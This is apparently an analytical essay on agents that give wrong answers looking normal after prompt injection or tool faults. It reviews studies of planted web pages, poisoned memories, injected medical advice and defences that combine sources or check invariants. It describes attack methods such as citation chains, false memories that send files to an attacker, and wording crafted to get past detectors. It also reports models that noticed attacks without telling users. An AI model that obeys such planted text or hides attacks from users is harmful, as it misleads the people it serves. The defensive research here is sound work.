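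Switching a hijacked agent to a weaker model is a poor response. The switch reduces what a person can learn from the answer, but the agent keeps its tools and permissions, and the weaker model may be easier to hijack. *RerouteGuard* (2026) warns that attackers can manipulate a system that chooses between models into sending their requests to a weaker, less secure one. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. An attacker might therefore plant one passage to trigger the fallback and another to attack the weaker model.

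### Telling the user or staying silent

The main reason for silence is that an attacker who sees every refusal can reword a request until it gets through. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic gives a version of this argument. According to the statement, people can probe visible safeguards, so the company has to make them robust, which takes time. It could target invisible ones more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic nevertheless called its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users should be able to see the safeguards and the reasons for them.

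A safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic has a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.03%, far below the 1% in the example. But most of the people it affects may still be innocent. If one request in 10,000 had been of the kind Anthropic wanted to limit, at least two thirds of the affected requests would have been false alarms.

In the original example, the detector flags 101 innocent requests for every hostile one. An announced refusal already keeps the answer from the attacker. Silently giving a worse answer adds only the chance that the attacker may not notice, which would have to outweigh the harm of misleading 101 innocent users. The attacker may also soon find out by running the code or sending the same request from another account, while an innocent user has less reason to suspect the answer.

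Weakening answers without telling users also makes the detector harder to improve. Users who see a notice can complain, and Anthropic asks for reports of wrongly blocked requests so that it can narrow its safeguards. Users may otherwise conclude that the model is bad at the task, and the company then hears about fewer of its false alarms. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly preferred mechanisms that fail by refusing access, because people notice when they are wrongly refused.

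The case for silence is even weaker when the attack comes from a third party. If a stranger's email hijacks an assistant, the user is the victim and needs to know. The harness can show the user a warning that the stranger never sees, as long as the assistant doesn't repeat it in an automatic reply.

At the shop, the customer may be the attacker, but the agent can withhold exactly what set off the check without lying. It can say that a member of staff will look at the refund, provided that somebody does, and the harness can record the reason for the staff. The shop can also publish its $100 limit, because knowing the limit doesn't help anyone get past it. It has good reason to keep private the phrases that set off the fraud detector, because knowing them would help an attacker avoid it.

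## Whether silent wrong answers are harmless

When a hijacked agent gives a wrong answer that looks normal, no check detects the attack, so nobody gets a warning. Some designers would accept such answers once permissions, typed handoffs and output checks have ruled out anything worse. Whether they are right depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do before somebody corrects it.

### The case for accepting them

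Unlike sending a secret to a stranger or deleting the only copy of a file, a wrong answer usually causes harm only when somebody acts on it, so there is still a chance to catch it. If the harm is about as small as the benefit of a correct answer, the system also meets Avižienis and colleagues' definition of fail-safe.

People who use agents already have to allow for mistakes. Suppose an agent answers 5% of ordinary requests wrongly, one request in 10,000 carries an attack, and 2% of attacks succeed. A million requests then produce about 50,000 ordinary wrong answers and two that an attacker caused. Users who check important answers for ordinary mistakes also have some protection against those caused by attacks.

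Ruling out silent wrong answers would also mean giving up tasks that depend on outside text. An agent that summarises email or compares products has to read what strangers write, and anything it reads can mislead it.

The two answers would do as much total harm as the 50,000 only if each were 25,000 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake. That is hard to imagine for an agent that recommends restaurants, but not for one that mostly answers trivial questions and occasionally advises on a large contract.

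### What an attacker adds to an ordinary mistake

An attacker chooses which wrong answer the agent gives. Suppose an agent compares ten suppliers, picks the wrong one 5% of the time, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine worse suppliers. It then wrongly picks each of them about once in 180 comparisons. If one of them plants text that makes the agent pick it one time in five, that supplier wins 36 times as often.

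The attacker can also aim at a single decision. Text hidden in one bid affects only the contract that bid is for, so the agent's average accuracy over a year is weak evidence of its accuracy on that contract. The attacker has a reason to make the wrong answer look ordinary, which makes the error resemble the dangerous undetected failures that safety engineers worry about most.

Finally, the attacker can repeat the error. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on long tasks, includes a shopping agent that reads persuasive text in search results and on product pages, such as "Athletes choose premium". The agent bought a shirt for $49.99 after seeing one for $13.71, whereas agents that were not attacked chose close to the lowest price. A buyer who loses $36.28 this way may never complain. If the same text caused this loss for 10,000 buyers, the total would be $362,800. Repetition also weakens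 the argument from rarity, because when a planted page appears in every search for a product, every request about that product exposes the agent to the attack.

### Judgment integrity

An agent with permission to buy a shirt breaks no rule by buying an expensive one. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give a name to the property that such an attack violates. They argue that a secure agent needs four properties. Instruction integrity means that every action traces back to an instruction from the user, and data flow integrity means that data does not reach places where it should not go. Tool integrity means that the agent's tools do only what they advertise. Judgment integrity means that irrelevant text from an attacker does not change the agent's decisions:

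J(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = J(*q*, *d*)

Here *q* is the user's request, *d* is the untrusted material the agent has to read, J is the decision the agent reaches, and δ is something an attacker adds to the material. The equation has to hold for every δ that would not change a correct reasoner's answer.

In the main example, an agent reviews a research paper whose author has inserted a sentence calling it "widely regarded by leading experts as the best work in this field". The sentence does not improve the research, so the score should stay the same. If the score rises from 5 to 8, the author gets what they wanted, even though the agent only read the paper and returned a score, as the user asked. In another example, planted product reviews lead a shopping agent to misjudge quality and make a poor purchase.

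Qu and colleagues find that CaMeL fully enforces instruction integrity and data flow integrity but does not protect judgment integrity. Progent does not protect it either, because both systems control tool calls, and an agent can produce a biased review without making an unauthorised call. A typed handoff has the same limit, since it can carry a false value of the right type. Separating the agent from the untrusted text does not help here, because the agent needs that text as evidence for its decision.

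An agent that gave every paper a 5 would satisfy the definition perfectly, so a designer also has to measure accuracy. The definition is also hard to apply to lies. An invented clinical trial is irrelevant only if the reasoner knows it is fake, and an agent often has no way to find out. Researchers can still detect many violations by running an agent with and without an addition to its input and comparing its decisions. An agent in ordinary use can't make this comparison because it receives only the altered input.

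### How often attackers can steer an answer

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how often false web pages lead a search agent to recommend an attacker's product. They prepared 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and placed false pages among ten search results that were otherwise real. Each of 13 models answered every question seven times, once with clean results and once under each of six kinds of manipulation, for a total of 308 cases per model.

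The success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. It also depended heavily on the kind of manipulation:

| Manipulation | Average success over 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to the agent | 0.3% |
| One page that poses as an authority | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seem to agree independently | 24.8% |
| A false authority, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

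Most of these models ignored hidden commands, but false evidence still misled them. With Gemini 3 Flash, the attack's success rate rose from 39% to 77% when the number of seemingly independent pages increased from one to three, while repeating the same page made little difference. These rates assume that the attacker has already got the pages into the search results, which takes some work.

Counting only outright recommendations misses part of the effect. When the chain of citations failed to win a recommendation, 15% of the answers still moved substantially towards the attacker's goal. But the wrong answers were partly detectable. A separate model that saw only the question and the answer rated the answers' credibility at 0.39 out of 1 on average after successful attacks and 0.79 after failed ones. The models that had written the answers were less critical. On attacks involving consumer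 technology, they rated their own corrupted answers at 0.61, while the separate model rated them at 0.30.

A recommendation can be one step away from a harmful action. Chen and colleagues also asked models which add-on to install for the agent platform OpenClaw, and planted pages promoting one that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini recommended it in all ten scenarios and wrote out the exact installation command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it, but it also gave no useful answer in any of the ten scenarios when the search results were clean. In eight of them, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons.

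Some attacks need no false text. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers altered a picture of a candy watch so that a model would represent it much like a picture of an Apple Watch. They put the altered picture in a page of Amazon search results, and OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than its competitors.

Bad advice can do far more damage in medicine. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They ran each of 12 scenarios three times per model with an injection and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations. In the attacked conversations, they added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment and backed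 some of them with invented guidelines or research reviews.

The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 conversations without an attack (3.7%). The simulated patient then asked about safety, a question that might expose a mistake. The model's final reply still contained the unsafe recommendation in 75 of the attacked conversations (69.4%).

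In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried a refined attack on larger models, with a pregnant patient as the target. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. None of the three recommended it without the attack.

The attacker in this study could alter the patient's own message, as a malicious browser extension might, so these rates do not apply to attacks that rely on an ordinary planted web page. Newer models have since replaced all six that Lee and colleagues tested, and no real patient or doctor took part. But the attack used no tools, stole no secrets and needed no permissions, so limits on the agent's tools would not have changed the advice.

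### Whether people notice

The case for tolerating wrong answers relies on somebody catching the serious ones. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested this with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

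About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the group given correct suggestions and 73.3% in the group given flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if those cases account for the whole loss, accuracy on them fell by about 28 points. The trial was small and used written cases, and researchers introduced the errors, but errors planted by an attacker would look much the same to a physician.

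Earlier correct answers may make a later wrong one more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI product was simulated.

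Other evidence is more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. Cardiologists working with AMIE caught most of these errors and made fewer errors overall. However, they often described the false statements as mild, and AMIE corrected itself when asked about them. An attacker would probably choose a more serious error, and Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a hijacked model may keep asserting it.

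Shoppers seem to notice even less. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when the search engine ranked those books higher, and 61.2% of the time when the chatbot was told to promote them. Only 22.3% of that chatbot group reported noticing any bias.

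When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, 14.6% noticed, but it was less persuasive, with 40.7% choosing a sponsored book. The steering came from whoever ran the chatbot. An attacker who got in through a product page would have less control over the conversation, so these figures are better evidence of what people notice than of what an injection can achieve.

### False memories that outlast the task

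Many assistants store facts about a user and load them in later conversations. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested whether a single malicious document could make an assistant store false information about a user. In their example, a marketing page makes the assistant remember that the user prefers a certain brand of drinks. Weeks later, the user asks the assistant what to order for a party.

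The attack has to succeed three times. The assistant has to store the false memory, a later conversation has to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately. The table shows the results for false preferences and beliefs when the later request was on a related topic:

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Used, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
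| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |

For GPT-5.5, multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 50% chance that the document affects one later conversation on the topic. But the memory persists after that conversation. If each related conversation had an independent 50% chance of using it, the chance that at least one of five would do so would be 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. The true figure is probably lower, because some false memories may never influence the model.

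A stored falsehood is harder to catch than the document it came from. A filter that scans for injected commands finds none in the later conversation, which contains only what looks like an ordinary fact about the user. A memory manager also retrieved false preferences only 3% to 8% of the time when the later request was on an unrelated topic, so someone checking random conversations would seldom see their effects. Rinard and colleagues' failure-oblivious servers could tolerate errors because each error did not spread far, and persistent memory removes that advantage.

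A false memory can also lead an agent to take a harmful action, not just give a wrong answer. One of the paper's examples is a false memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address, which belongs to the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 6.5% of the false memories about actions like this, while GPT-5.5 stored 91.5%. When agents retrieved one of these memories during a related task, they acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model.

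Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the public web interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude, choosing from attacks that had already succeeded. It planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. An optimised warning in the system prompt cut storage of false preferences to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even against attacks adapted to the warning, but on Kimi K2.6 an adapted attack still worked 64.6% of the time.

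### When a model recognises an attack and the user never hears of it

In some of the failed attacks in the same study, the model did not tell the user about the attack. Pulipaka and colleagues reproduce the private reasoning of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 in runs where the system had marked the document as untrusted. Both models recognised a suspicious instruction, decided not to save anything, and answered the user's question normally without mentioning the attack. In the runs they reproduce from Claude Sonnet 4.6, there was no such marking or other defence, but the model told the user that the document contained what appeared to be a prompt injection and that it would not act on it.

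The researchers also sorted the replies from undefended runs in which the assistant stored nothing. For false preferences, GPT-5.5 openly refused or called the content untrusted in 2 of 478 such runs (0.4%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 284 of 678 (41.9%). The models may not have noticed the attack in some of the silent runs, so these counts do not measure how often a model recognised an attack and kept quiet.

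These users received correct answers, and their runs would count as successes for the defence when measured by attack success rate. But a user who isn't told about the attack may give the same document to another assistant, or forward it to a colleague whose assistant is easier to fool. The operator also loses a chance to find the attacker.

Monitoring a model's reasoning is not a dependable way to detect attacks either. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, searched the reasoning of hijacked agents for words such as "suspicious". With Qwen-2.5-14B, a small open model, only 6.2% of hijacked runs on simulated banking tasks showed any clear resistance before the agent complied, and 66.1% showed no hesitation. A keyword search misses doubts phrased in other words, and stronger models may reason differently. Still, an alarm triggered by expressions of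 doubt would have missed most of these attacks.

### Silent failures without an attacker

Even when nobody is attacking them, agents produce wrong results that look right. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 programming tasks with known security risks to seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o mini. They examined 1,030 traces, the records of what the agents did, and confirmed 170 silent failures (16.5%), in which the agent's code ran and passed the available tests but had a security flaw.

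In one task, a program built a command from a user's input and passed it to a shell, so a malicious user could run their own commands. The agent added a length check for the input and renamed some variables, but it kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed. The agent left out a needed protection in 48.2% of the 170 failures, introduced a new flaw in 30.6%, and provided inadequate protection in the rest.

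Several of the systems had a separate reviewer agent, but these reviewers did not stop the failures. All seven systems used the same model, GPT-4o mini, and Bai and colleagues found similar insecure solutions in different systems, so a shared weakness may partly explain why the reviewers failed. GPT-4o mini is also far weaker than current coding models, and the tasks were all security-related, so 16.5% is not an estimate for software in general.

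Both sides can cite this study. If one fix in six is already insecure, an occasional insecure fix from an attacker adds little to the total. But the attacker's flaw would be hard to distinguish from the others, and the attacker would know where it was, whereas anyone who wants to exploit an accidental flaw has to find it first.

### What AgentDojo's scores leave out

Most of the defences that restrict an agent's tools have been tested on AgentDojo, so how much their results mean depends on what it measures. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each user task with an attacker's goal. For example, a user might ask how many appointments they have on a certain day, while text in the calendar tells the agent to email a security code to a stranger. One program checks whether the agent completed the user's task, another checks whether it carried out the attacker's goal, and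 both return only yes or no.

These checks produce three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked tasks it completes correctly, with no side effects from the attack.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

Suppose the user has three appointments. If the agent stops and reports a suspicious calendar entry, it fails the user's task, and the attacker fails too. If it answers "two", the benchmark gives it the same scores. The benchmark would count "two" as a successful attack only if its designer had made that answer the attacker's goal.

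The table shows two invented systems, each with 100 attacked tasks:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 70 | 70 |
| Visible failures | 29 | 1 |
| Silent wrong answers | 1 | 29 |
| Attacker's goal reached | 0 | 0 |
| Utility under attack | 70% | 70% |
| Targeted attack success rate | 0% | 0% |

System A returns 71 results that look normal, of which one (about 1.4%) is wrong. System B returns 99, of which 29 (about 29%) are wrong. The two systems have identical AgentDojo scores, even though a user can rely on nearly every result from System A but has to check every result from System B.

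An attack success rate of zero can also result from inaction. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions. The researchers found in the records that the agent had often put off financial actions because it lacked details. They then told it to act without asking for clarification, so that they would not mistake its caution for resistance to attacks. Putting off a payment is a visible failure and may well be the right response, but the score is the same as if the agent had recognised the attack.

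The zeros FIDES and SPA achieved on AgentDojo are good evidence that both systems block the attackers' chosen actions, but very little evidence of how many tasks ended in a wrong answer that looked right. The program that checks the user's task already inspects the agent's answer and changes, so a researcher could in principle extend it to separate visible failures from silent ones.

### When a wrong answer really is harmless

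Some wrong answers matter too little to be worth preventing. In the e-book experiment, people in the chatbot groups kept their book rather than take a dollar about as often as people who had used the search engine. The steering changed which book they chose, but apparently not how much they valued it. But the harm has to be counted across everyone who gets the same answer. A seller who can repeatedly trick buyers into overpaying for a shirt gains a lot, even if each buyer loses little.

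When more depends on the answer, somebody has to check it before anyone acts on it, using evidence the attacker could not have written. For example, a shop can compare a refund with the order's price in its own records. Asking the same model whether it is sure does not provide such evidence, and neither does a human review based only on the agent's summary. A person who reads a false security alert in a Gemini summary can check it by opening their account settings directly, but calling the number in the alert would connect them to the attacker.

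It also matters how far the error spreads. Suppose a false note in a customer's file gets its author an undeserved $100 refund every month, the most the shop's cap allows. Before each refund, staff have a chance *c* of spotting the note, and they delete it when they do. The expected loss in dollars over *n* months is:

L = 100 × [(1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² + … + (1 − *c*)^*n*]

| Chance of spotting the note each month | Loss after 1 month | Loss after 20 months |
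|---|---|---|
| 5% | $95 | $1,219 |
| 30% | $70 | $233 |

If the false claim affects only one refund, the shop loses less than $100 on average even when its checks are poor. If the claim stays in the file, the quality of the checks makes a difference of almost $1,000. The results for the physicians in Pakistan and the radiologists suggest that a designer should not assume that *c* is high just because a trained person sees the answer.

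Acting on some wrong answers even once can cause permanent damage, so finding the error later does not help. For example, a pregnant patient might take thalidomide on a chatbot's advice. The same advice does much less harm if the patient needs a prescription and the doctor works from a medical record that shows the pregnancy.

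## Limiting wrong answers and making them visible

An agent that relies on a single web page gives a wrong answer whenever that page is false. If the agent reads several pages, its designer can prevent any single page from determining the answer.

### Combining answers from separate sources

In robust aggregation, the model produces a separate answer from each source, so a hostile source can corrupt only the answer based on it. A fixed rule then combines the answers while limiting each source's influence.

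The shopping agent that Jacob and colleagues built scores each review's support for the product from 0 to 10 and uses the median, the middle score. Suppose a mediocre kettle has seven reviews, some of which are false and score 10. The table shows the worst case, in which the false reviews replace the lowest honest scores.

| False reviews among the seven | Median if honest scores are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Median if honest scores are 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
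|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |

Three or fewer false reviews can't push the median above the highest honest score. They do less damage when the honest reviewers agree, as in the last column. With four false reviews, the attacker controls the middle score and can set the median to anything.

If a product has seven honest reviews, an attacker who can only add reviews needs eight false ones to control the result completely. If it has one honest review, two false ones are enough. The agent also receives the number of reviews, so it can account for a small sample, but eight false reviews are not hard to write.

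### RobustRAG and its guarantee

Answers in ordinary language have no median. "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing, but a simple vote would count them as different answers. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a system called RobustRAG. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for relevant passages and a model answers from them.

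The guarantee is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions. The system retrieves ten passages, the model answers from each one alone, and the answer with the most votes wins. Suppose an attacker can insert one passage, which pushes out the tenth. If the other nine answers split six to three, the attacker can only narrow the vote to six to four, so the result stays the same whatever the inserted passage contains. If they split five to four, the attacker can force a tie, so the result is no longer guaranteed.

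For free text, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passage. One hostile passage can raise a keyword's count by only one, so it can affect only keywords close to the cut-off. Xiang and colleagues generated the final answer for every combination of these borderline keywords and counted a question as certified only if all the answers were correct.

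With Mistral-7B, a small open model, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions about current events correctly when nobody attacked it, compared with 69% for an undefended system. Xiang and colleagues could prove that it would answer 38% of the questions correctly even if one passage in ten was hostile. They had no proof either way for the other questions. Under an actual prompt injection attack, RobustRAG answered 72% correctly, compared with 5% for the undefended system. The defense reduced the quality of long answers more, because keywords lose much of the content. On short biographies, the quality score fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100 even without an attack.

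The certificate assumes a limit on the number of hostile passages. When five of the ten passages were hostile, certified accuracy fell to zero. Computing the certificate also requires clean passages and the correct answer, so it measures how robust a system is on test questions but can't guarantee an answer that a user has just received.

Useful passages also have to outnumber hostile ones, but a search may find few useful ones. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that on average only 26% of the search results for a set of current-events questions contained the correct answer word for word. Three hostile pages among ten results could therefore outnumber the useful ones.

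### Dropping sources that contradict the rest

ReliabilityRAG avoids RobustRAG's loss of detail by choosing whole documents instead of keywords. The main model first answers from each document alone, and a smaller model checks each pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and the main model reads those documents in full.

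Suppose an agent looks up the deadline for a grant. Three results give 14 May and two give 30 May, so the system keeps the larger set. If each date has two results, it keeps the set with the higher-ranked results, because attackers usually find it harder to get a page to the top of search results than to the bottom.

Shen and colleagues compared the systems with GPT-4o mini and ten search results, one of which contained a prompt injection in the attacked runs:

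| System | Questions correct, no attack | Attack in first result | Attack in tenth result | Biography score, no attack | Attack in first result | Attack in tenth result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 77% | 49% | 64% | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG lost about one point on each task, while RobustRAG lost six on the questions and almost 20 on the biographies. Reading each document separately takes little extra time. With Mistral-7B, the median time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

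If the contradiction detector never made a mistake, ReliabilityRAG would keep exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half were hostile. For an imperfect detector, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a hostile document getting through shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are hostile, that the detector's error rates stay below certain limits, and that its errors are independent. The guarantee is weak for only ten documents, so they also ran simulations. Even when the detector missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between honest and hostile documents, hostile documents rarely got through unless there were more than about three.

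An attacker can try to break the assumption of independent errors by finding wording that the detector misses every time. Shen and colleagues tried this by writing injections that made the model answer "A or B", which their detector rarely treats as a contradiction of "A". They tested these on a version of the system that samples from 50 results, with higher-ranked results more likely to be picked. When the hostile page was the top result, it reached the final set for 72.4% of questions, up from 61.4% with an ordinary injection. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose "A" when other pages supported it.

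But 61.4% is already high. A system that relies on the search ranking gives the most influence to an attacker whose page ranks first. When the same page ranked last, it got through for only 0.8% of questions.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, describe a system that turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then forms every possible group of three from eight retrieved texts and picks a group near the centre of the majority. The researchers prove a limit on how far poisoned texts can move the chosen embedding, but not that the answer stays correct. Two sentences that differ only in whether they call a drug safe during pregnancy, for example, might have very similar embeddings.

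The proof also requires more than half of the groups to be free of poisoned texts. Eight texts form 56 groups of three. One poisoned text leaves 35 clean groups, which is enough, but two leave only 20. With these settings, the guarantee therefore holds only if at most one of the eight texts is poisoned.

In tests with Mistral-7B on questions that require combining facts from several texts, PRA-RAG reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 3%. It answered only 37% of the attacked questions correctly, compared with 55% for an undefended system that was not under attack. About 60% of its answers were therefore wrong but did not count as successful attacks.

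All three systems count texts rather than authors, and one person can write many texts. In the search-agent experiments by Chen and colleagues, pages that only appeared independent were much more persuasive than a single page. A designer could count pages with the same owner as one source, but an attacker can register several domains. Aggregation also needs several sources that have the answer, and only one customer saw the vase arrive.

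### Testing whether a tool's result is possible

When an agent queries a database, it usually has only one service to ask. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) examines services that return wrong results without an error message because of server faults or mistaken requests, rather than attacks. Of 15 public research services tested, 11 did this for at least one plausible request mistake. For example, the chemistry database ChEMBL ignored a filter with a slightly wrong name and reported 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225.

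Their system, SilentGuard, tests each result against invariants, which are properties that the results of any correct service must have. For counts, the main invariant is:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Here N is the number of records the service reports for a condition. Suppose the shop had 400 orders in March, and 30 of them included a vase. A correct service reports 30 March orders with a vase, 370 without one, and 400 in total. If the service ignores the condition about vases, it reports 400 for all three queries. The first two counts should add up to the third, but 400 + 400 is not 400, so at least one of the counts must be wrong. The harness sends the extra queries itself and can make this check without the true number.

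Dip and colleagues gave seven open-weight models 36 counting tasks on a catalogue of 400 records, and introduced six kinds of fault into the server. They compared several ways of responding to a failed check:

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers under faults | Range across models | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
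| Warn the agent and let it say the count cannot be determined | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the value | 1.7% | 0–3.7% | 84.9% |

The warning barely helped, even though the agents' average stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 after a warning and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned it. The agents reported the number anyway, apparently because they assumed they had to give one. Allowing them to abstain helped a great deal on average, but one model still gave wrong answers 59% of the time.

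Permission without evidence had almost no effect, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong. A separate model that judged the results without seeing the extra queries did little better. Even when the harness blocked whatever that model flagged, 70.8% of answers were wrong. When the judge could see the extra queries and the harness enforced its verdict, wrong answers fell to 6.1%.

Newer models had the same problem. GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of faulty runs without a check, but in none when the harness withheld the value. It also responded much better to a warning, which cut its wrong answers to 11.3%, while two other GPT-5.6 models still gave wrong answers more than half the time after a warning.

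Withholding a failed count matters even when the harness also checks the final answer. In one variant, the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left failed counts visible. The open models then gave wrong answers in 8.8% of runs, partly because they kept rewording the query until another count passed.

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by returning no answer. Under these faults, 95.8% of its runs ended without a count, and only 2.4% ended with a correct one. But when the agent used real services and its documentation contained a wrong filter name, SilentGuard rejected the name and listed the valid ones, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%.

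The checks can also miss faults that their designers did not expect. After finishing the method, Dip and colleagues wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%. An alternative that tried to calculate the correct count returned more correct answers, but also 49 wrong ones marked as verified, which users have even less reason to doubt than ordinary wrong answers.

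An attacker who controls the service can defeat the check by reporting false numbers that still satisfy the identity. To exaggerate the number of March orders with a vase, the attacker could make the service report 50 with a vase, 350 without one and 400 in total. An attacker who can add records doesn't need to control the service. If someone files 20 false complaints about a rival's vases, the database counts them correctly and every invariant holds. The check shows only that the service's answers agree with each other, not that the records are true.

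The harness's final check might still limit a hijacked model. The harness accepts only a checked count, so the model could not simply invent one, but it could report a checked count that answers a different question. Dip and colleagues did not test the system against attacks.

### Answering fewer questions

For a system that sometimes declines to answer, coverage is the share of tasks it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Risk alone is misleading, because a system can bring it close to zero by answering only the easiest tasks.

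Dip and colleagues calculated both rates for a mixture in which a quarter of the tasks run into a fault. SilentGuard answers 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. An unguarded agent answers 90%, and 24.6% of those are wrong. For 100 tasks, this gives:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded agent | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| SilentGuard | 65 | 2 | 33 |

SilentGuard gives up about three correct answers to avoid about 20 wrong ones. If a missing answer does no harm, this is worthwhile whenever a wrong answer does at least a sixth as much harm as a correct answer does good. But someone may have to handle the 23 additional unanswered tasks, so the shop would also count their time. An attacker can add to that work by causing abstentions, as is true of any check that stops a system.

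Letting the model decide when to abstain can lose far more correct answers. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the count check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%. But the share of correct answers when there was no fault also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, which suggests that the models mostly refused to answer.

A system that aggregates votes can abstain when the lead is too small. Suppose seven of ten pages give 14 May as the grant deadline, two give 30 May and one gives no date. The 14 May answer would still lead if any four pages were removed. If the designer expects at most two hostile pages, the system can answer when the lead is at least three votes and otherwise report that the sources disagree. Ordinary code can run this check without knowing the correct answer, but the check is only as reliable as the designer's estimate of how many pages an attacker controls.

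### Showing where an answer came from

An assistant can also list its sources so the user can judge them. Google's AI summaries do this. The Pew Research Center found that 88% of the summaries in its study cited at least three sources. The study used browsing records from March 2025 that 900 American adults had agreed to share.

Few people used those links. TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* reports Pew's finding that users clicked a source inside the summary in just 1% of cases. They clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time when a summary appeared and 15% when none did. People report somewhat more interest when surveyed. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, cites a UK Ipsos survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The survey was part of a study for online publishers,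 who lose visitors when people don't click.

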